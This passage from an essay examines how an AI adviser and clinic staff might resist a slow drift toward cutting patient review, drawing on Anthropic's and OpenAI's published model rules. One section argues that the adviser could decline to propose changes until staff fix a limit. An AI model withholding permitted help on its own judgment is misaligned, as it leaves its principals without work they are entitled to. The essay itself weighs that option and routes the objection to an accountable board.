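That is 1.4 per cent for the clinic's 21 settings and about six in a million for the self-torturer's 1,001. A model could therefore pass the random test almost perfectly and still approve every step of a chain whose end it ranks below its start.

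The clinic could test its adviser more directly with 21 questions, one for each of the 20 pairs of neighbouring settings and one for the pair at the two ends. Passing would not show that the adviser's values are right, because a system that always chose less review would also answer consistently.

### What the adviser could do before the first step

If the adviser foresees that the staff will probably go all the way to setting 20 once they start, it could tell them. To be useful, this disclosure has to predict what the staff will approve as well as list what the adviser will propose. For example, the adviser might explain that the first five changes are real improvements, but that people who get used to each level tend to approve the next, and that the likely end is worth −20 by today's standard. Knowing what is coming also lets overseers reason backwards and avoid a money pump.

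Disclosure isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't limit people's choices for their own good. It also doesn't withhold any gains, although worried staff might refuse every change and miss the 2.5 units available at setting 5. The forecast may also be wrong, particularly if the adviser works out its proposals as it goes.

The adviser could also propose whole packages by asking staff at the start to choose among settings 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. By their initial standard, they would pick 5. Their standard couldn't drift between votes because there would be only one vote. They could still make the five changes gradually and stop early if errors rose more than expected.

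Packages don't have to withhold gains, as long as staff can split them up and add their own. If staff lacked that right, the adviser would gain the power of an agenda-setter. Packages can also discourage scrutiny. Tao and colleagues point out that commercial writing assistants typically list many suggestions and then prompt users once to apply them all, which makes accepting everything the easiest choice. The clinic's staff should compare several end states instead of approving a bundle of steps with one click.

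A third option is for the adviser to flag the cumulative change. With the sixth proposal, it would report that the change would cut review by five percentage points, bringing the total cut since the start to 30 points. By the initial formula, the total harm would be 3.6 units, in exchange for $6 million a year. This withholds nothing from the staff and leaves the decision with them, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. Two or three warnings at levels the staff chose in advance would probably work better than 20. The adviser should also send them to someone outside the clinic, since staff who have drifted may accept the figures but not be concerned by them.

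Finally, the adviser could decline to propose the first change. By the initial standard, this is right if the staff have less than an eight-in-nine chance of stopping at setting 5 and would otherwise slide to setting 20. The adviser may estimate that chance better than the staff, but an error in either direction can harm the clinic. If the true chance is 95 per cent, declining forgoes an expected gain of 1.375 units. If it is 80 per cent, going ahead brings an expected loss of 2 units.

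The charges of paternalism and withheld gains are much more serious here, especially if the adviser stays silent, because the staff can't correct a mistaken prediction that they don't know about. The adviser would do better to explain that it won't recommend the first change until the staff have signed a contract that fixes a limit. They could then sign, look for advice elsewhere or make the change themselves.

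The charge of paternalism is strongest when a choice affects only the person making it, as with the man who wants to be a poet. The clinic's staff are deciding for patients, so an adviser that objects on the patients' behalf isn't overriding anyone's authority over their own life. But the patients didn't appoint the adviser, so it should take its objection to someone accountable to them, such as the hospital's board, and let the board decide.

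### What the developers' rules ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly explains the company's reasons and leaves its AI model, Claude, to judge, but it also sets a few "hard constraints", things that Claude should never do. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, says that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated.

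*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it puts safety and the hard constraints first mainly because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good values will fail. The clinic has the same reason to set a fixed limit before its standard can drift.

Anthropic also wants Claude to keep to its hard constraints when faced with a seemingly compelling argument for breaking them, even one that Claude came up with itself. Claude may grant that the argument is interesting and still refuse. This is resolute choice, but it applies only to extreme cases such as helping to build biological weapons. In ordinary work, Anthropic wants Claude to point out when a plan seems mistaken and then respect the decision of the people it works for. An adviser that followed this would warn the clinic about the sixth change and, if the staff still wanted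 it, help them make it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, describes a chain of command with five levels. In that version, users could not override the top-level rules by argument or instruction, and a later instruction replaced an earlier one at the same level.

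This matters if the clinic's staff want the adviser to enforce their limit. If they tell it at setting 0 to stop at setting 5, then tell it at setting 10 to carry on, the adviser follows the later instruction. The limit will last only if someone with higher authority, such as the hospital that sets up the adviser, puts it where the staff can't change it.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI also asked models to mention briefly when a conversation might conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then respect the user's decision. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. Both changes could help at the clinic, where an adviser should correct staff who think review has hardly changed, and admit when it can't foresee where its proposals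 will lead.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) released a set of tests of how well models follow the Spec. The clinic would need its own tests for its rule.

### Whether an AI would keep the commitment better

A good reason to give the rule to the adviser is that the adviser doesn't have to get used to gradual changes. The clinic can start a fresh copy with the staff's original standard and no record of the months since, and that copy would judge setting 6 as it would have on the first day. People can't forget two years of light review in the same way. Saebo and colleagues found that violations tended to increase as the models worked through more tasks, which is another reason to start a fresh copy periodically. The clinic could also test the adviser on thousands of proposals and arguments before relying on it,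 which it could never do with a committee.

Developers often replace their models, and this firmness may not carry over, because a new model may interpret the same rule differently. The clinic should therefore run the same tests on every new version before switching to it.

A firm commitment is also dangerous if it is wrong. Carroll and colleagues warned that serving someone's initial preferences can make early mistakes permanent. An AI adviser could repeat a mistake in many places at once. If a thousand clinics use one adviser whose limit is too strict, they all miss the same gains. A thousand committees would probably set different limits, and the clinics that went further could show the others whether it was safe.

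Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, agrees that it should be easy to amend for now, but objects that it doesn't establish who has to approve the changes. So before the first step, the clinic should name who can move its own line and what evidence they need. The adviser may present that evidence, but it should not be able to release itself from the line.

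### Giving the rule to both

If the staff and the adviser each hold the line, the clinic passes it only when both fail. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one holds is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

By the initial formula, accepting the first five changes is then worth 22.5 × 0.96 − 20 = 1.6 units, compared with −2 units with either safeguard alone. Two safeguards together can therefore justify taking the early gains even when each is too weak by itself.

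This advantage disappears if the same cause makes both the staff and the adviser fail. A misleading study could persuade both, or the adviser's developer may have trained it to give answers that users approve of. If shared causes would make both fail in more than one case in nine, the chance that the rule holds stays below the required 8/9, however reliable they otherwise are. The staff should therefore get their error counts from someone other than the adviser, and the adviser should judge proposals by the original standard, not by the staff's current approval.

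A second safeguard also makes a badly placed line harder to correct. If the staff and the adviser each independently recognised good evidence for moving it 70 per cent of the time, they would both recognise it only 49 per cent of the time. An outside board should be able to move the line on evidence such as an audit, even if the staff or the adviser disagrees.

The staff, the adviser and the board could divide the work. The staff would set the limit at the start, when they know what they are trying to protect and have not yet got used to anything else. The adviser would keep a running total of the changes and propose nothing past the limit, and the board would decide whether to move it. If the staff's values later drifted, this would do less damage because they would not be the only ones applying the rule. The adviser's misunderstandings would also matter less, because it would not have set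 the limit.
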